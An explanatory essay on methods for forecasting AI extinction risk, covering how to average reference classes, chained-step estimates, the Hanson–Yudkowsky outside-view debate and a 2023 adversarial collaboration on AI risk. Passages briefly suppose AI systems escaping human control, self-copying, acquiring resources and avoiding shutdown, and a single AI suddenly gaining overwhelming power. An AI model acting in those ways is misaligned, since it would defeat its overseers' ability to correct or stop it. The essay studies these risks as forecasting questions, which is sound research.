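The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one class has the right rate and the weights are the chances that each class is the right one. Out of 1,000 worlds, 500 would then have a risk of 0.04%, 300 a risk of 2% and 200 a risk of 15%, so we should expect about 36 extinctions. The mean's weakness is that one class with a high rate can dominate it. Here the class with the least weight accounts for 83% of the expected extinctions, and the mean can't fall below 3% while that class keeps its rate and weight.

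The geometric mean makes more sense if the rates are rough estimates of the same quantity, each of which could be too high or too low by some factor. People often use it, or a version that averages odds, to pool forecasts from several people. Its weakness is that one very low estimate can greatly lower the average, and if any class with some weight implies a risk of zero, the average is zero.

The arithmetic mean seems the better choice for extinction, because reference classes such as the usual extinction rate of mammals and the fate of mammoths are more like rival theories than repeated measurements of the same thing. But all the classes could be wrong. A reader's comment on *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes tests by Monteith and colleagues (2011), in which averaging that assumed a single correct model did worse than a method that allowed for combinations of models. Those tests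 had many outcomes to score, unlike forecasts of extinction.

A forecaster who uses the arithmetic mean can update on new evidence before or after averaging, but updating before averaging also requires updating the weights. Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. Updating the average of 3.62% gives 27%. Updating each class separately and averaging with the old weights gives only 18%, which is wrong because the evidence also makes the most alarming class more credible. That class's weight should rise from 0.2 to about 0.35, and averaging with the corrected weights again gives 27%.

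### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

When forecasters multiply the chances of several steps, they have to estimate each one assuming the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds extremely powerful AI this century, a 10% chance that people lose control of it if it is built, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if they do. The chance of extinction by this route is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.6%.

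This method helps people see where they disagree, since a critic might accept the 80% and dispute the 10%. It is also useful when there are data on some of the steps, such as false alarms about nuclear attack. But it covers only the routes that the forecaster thought of, and small errors multiply. If each of five probabilities is too low by a factor of 1.5, the result is too low by a factor of 7.6.

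Splitting an argument into more steps can also lower the estimate for no good reason. Five steps at 60% each give a combined probability of 7.8%. If the forecaster splits each step in two, the ten new steps need to average about 77% to give the same result. A forecaster who gives each of them 70%, which sounds generous, ends up at 2.8%.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the outside view

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about whether past events are a good guide to the arrival of powerful AI. Hanson compared growth rates over very long periods. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years.

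Economic growth sped up by a factor of between 57 and 267 at each past jump. Another such jump would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson forecast a week to a month. The outside view implied the biggest economic upheaval in history here, so it doesn't always favour the status quo.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, accepted that the outside view works best for problems that resemble many earlier ones and on which people tend to be too optimistic. He argued that it fails when the underlying causes change, and that the best anyone can do then is reason about those causes and draw loose conclusions. His example was Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. All the data come from a period when human engineers designed the chips. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the design, progress should speed up, whatever the old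 trend was.

Hanson objected that theories about causes are too easy to invent. He thought people should first test them on familiar problems, because "far is just the wrong place to try new things". He relied on ideas from the economics of growth, which many researchers had already applied to other events, and thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that his newer ideas were as useful. Hanson gave a 25% to 50% chance that the historical pattern behind his own forecast would break. Their largest disagreement was about whether a single AI program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

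Neither approach did well at predicting what kind of AI would come first. Hanson expected computer emulations of human brains, and Yudkowsky expected AI that programmers would write by hand. The strongest systems today are neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, which fit neither description well.

In his later essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky accuses people of choosing whichever reference class suits them. One blogger had grouped the expected arrival of superhuman AI with religious beliefs in a coming new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky wrote that, if forced to pick a class himself, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their class was the right one.

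The essay also questions how widely the evidence for the outside view applies. In one experiment, students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they usually had in the past. Past completion dates are an excellent guide here because each new student essay is much like the earlier ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether farming is a good guide to AI.

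Hanson replied that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length, and that warning people that a type of argument is weak isn't the same as refusing to listen to it. He also asked about the track record of concepts like "self-improving". That question is fair because people can choose a convenient causal story as easily as a convenient reference class.

Yudkowsky wondered whether trends or causal reasoning had done better in the past when the two conflicted, but couldn't think of a case. *Model Combination and Adjustment* suggests one. Computer processors had for decades become faster at carrying out instructions one after another, but this progress stalled in about 2004 because of power and heat problems. According to a later comment on the essay, industry reports had identified the physical problems and roughly when they would become serious. But the commenter found nobody who had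 firmly predicted the stall, and reports from 2001 to 2005 still set targets that turned out to be far too high. The causal analysis was right about the obstacle, but experts didn't know whether engineers would find a way round it.

### Two months of organised disagreement

Discussion changed few minds about AI in the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues ran. Critics suggested that participants hadn't engaged enough with the other side's arguments. To test this, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

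The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had each given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists familiar with AI. The organisers found them with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups argued online and in moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

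The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. These are the median forecasts:

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
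| AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |

Severe harm includes extinction, the loss of half the population and a drastic fall in well-being. The two groups largely agreed that such harm was a serious possibility in the long run, but disagreed about how soon it might come. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045.

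Estimates on the main question changed only slightly, and little of that change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to recent advances in AI. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Yet both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem.

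Opponents in other fields also often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and the rest said it was complicated.

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone after humans had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something much smarter than themselves.

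This dispute over the burden of proof is largely about priors. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250 to reach 20%.

The two groups also broke the future into steps in opposite ways. Sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and some concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five items with a 50% chance each. The first list gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives about 97%. They differ because the first assumes that humanity survives if any item fails to happen, while the second assumes that it dies out. People who use this method therefore have to defend their choice of default outcome as well as the probability of each step.

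Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar evaluation group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this happened would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The researchers pooled the pair's probabilities for the finding, 15% and 31.5%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22%. The arithmetic mean is 23%, so the choice of average hardly matters when forecasts are this close.

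The groups also trusted different people. Sceptics would learn the most from whether superforecasters became more worried. A change of mind among leading AI safety researchers would strongly influence the concerned group but wouldn't move the median sceptic at all.

### What a forecaster can publish

A forecaster can let others check an estimate by publishing the reference classes considered, including rejected ones, along with their weights and how they were averaged. Someone who thinks the 15% class in the invented example deserves a weight of 0.1 can then work out that the estimate should be about 2.1%, and the two can argue about that weight. A forecaster who adjusts for causal evidence can also publish the likelihood ratios and say which arguments depend on the same assumptions.

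The forecaster can also say in advance what evidence would change the estimate, and by how much. These figures have to be consistent. Suppose the estimate is 3.6%, there is a 20% chance of some warning sign by 2030, and the sign would raise the estimate to 10%. If the sign doesn't appear, the estimate must fall to 2%, because 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. By the same reasoning, someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise to 1%.

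Forecasters should also state in advance whether an event would raise or lower their estimate. Participants in the adversarial collaboration forecast the risk of catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten would raise their estimate, eight would lower it and four wouldn't change it. Some thought such growth would mean people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would mean dangerous AI was closer. Without a statement in advance, either side could later claim the growth had supported its view.

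People aren't always good at predicting how they will respond to evidence. The concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly change their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying more attention to AI. A written record at least lets others notice this. The Forecasting Research Institute has released the study's anonymised forecasts and analysis code in *adversarial collab*. One sceptic, for instance, gave a 15% chance of a cyberattack killing or injuring at least 100 people before 2030, and said that such an attack would not change their 3% estimate of an AI catastrophe.
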